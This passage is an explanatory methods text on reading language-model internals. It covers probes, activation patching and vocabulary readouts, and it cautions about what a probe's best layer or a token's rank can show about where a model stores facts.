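However, a model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read. The researchers took the part of the vector that the four-way probe reads and copied it from one run into another. Doing this just after the options hardly changed the answer, even when the correct text had changed position. The effect was strong only at the opening parenthesis directly before the letter.

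A simpler signal, a separate probe score for each option, had an effect in much earlier layers. The probe reads this score at the line break after the option. Wong and colleagues swapped the letters of two options and then changed only these scores. When they gave each option the score its new letter had in the original run, this restored 87 percent of the original letter's advantage in Llama and 45 percent in Qwen. Using the score its text had in the original run did almost nothing. They take this to mean that the signal is tied to letters. But a correct text scores high in both runs, so by design, copying its score from one to the other changes almost nothing. The results also fit a signal that marks whether each option is right, which later layers combine with the option's letter.

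It is less certain whether the mark reflects the option's truth or the model's choice, because the paper describes the probes' target sometimes as the correct option and sometimes as the one the model will choose.

### From a layer number to a claim about knowledge

A probe's best layer is a poor guide to where a model stores a fact. A probe at layer 15 reads the sum of everything that the layers up to that point have written. Suppose that layer 8 moves true statements 2 units away from false ones and that no later layer changes this gap. If unrelated variation along the probe's direction has a standard deviation of 2 at layer 8 and 1 at layer 15, and both classes are normally distributed, the AUROC is

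$$\Phi\left(\frac{2}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.76 \quad\text{at layer 8,}\qquad \Phi\left(\frac{2}{1\cdot\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92 \quad\text{at layer 15.}$$

The best layer is 15, although nothing about truth entered after layer 8. The later layers only removed noise.

A probe supports the claim that a linear classifier can recover the label from one token position, at one layer, for one kind of statement and prompt. A careful report includes all four, along with the accuracy at the other layers and the rule for choosing the best one. For Marks and Tegmark's result, a careful report would include that the truth of short factual statements is linearly readable at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B over the closing punctuation, and that replacing vectors there changes how the model labels the statement. Shortening this to "truth is in the middle layers" would mislead anyone who works with arithmetic,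 because Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements was readable at much later layers.

A late rise in probability shows only that the output head gives a token more support at one position than it did a few layers earlier. The model may not have just retrieved the fact. Attention may have just copied the answer from the subject, or the model may have attached a letter to an option it had already chosen. The token may also be wrong, since Huang and colleagues saw nearly the same late rise in confident right and confident wrong answers. To show that the information is new, researchers would have to check that it wasn't already present at other positions, for example by tracing or by blocking attention. Without such a test, they can say that the probability of the answer rises after layer 26, but not that the model recalls the fact after that layer.

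Finally, a vector can contain a fact even when the corresponding token is not near the top of its vocabulary readout. Geva and colleagues found that when attention extracted an answer from a subject's vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in that vector's readout, out of some 50,000 tokens. Someone who looked only at the top ten would have wrongly concluded that the vector did not contain the answer.

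A token's high rank in the readout doesn't prove that the model is working out an answer either. In GPT-2, the top tokens in the readout at "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" before the model has processed the words that specify which fact about him to predict.

A low rank is evidence only that the output head can't yet pick out the token from that vector. A stronger case that the fact is absent would need a trained probe to fail too, and a patching test in which restoring the vector doesn't bring the answer back. Even then, the fact could be spread over several positions or encoded nonlinearly. Without those tests, a report should give the token's rank, layer and position, and leave open whether the model has the fact in another form.
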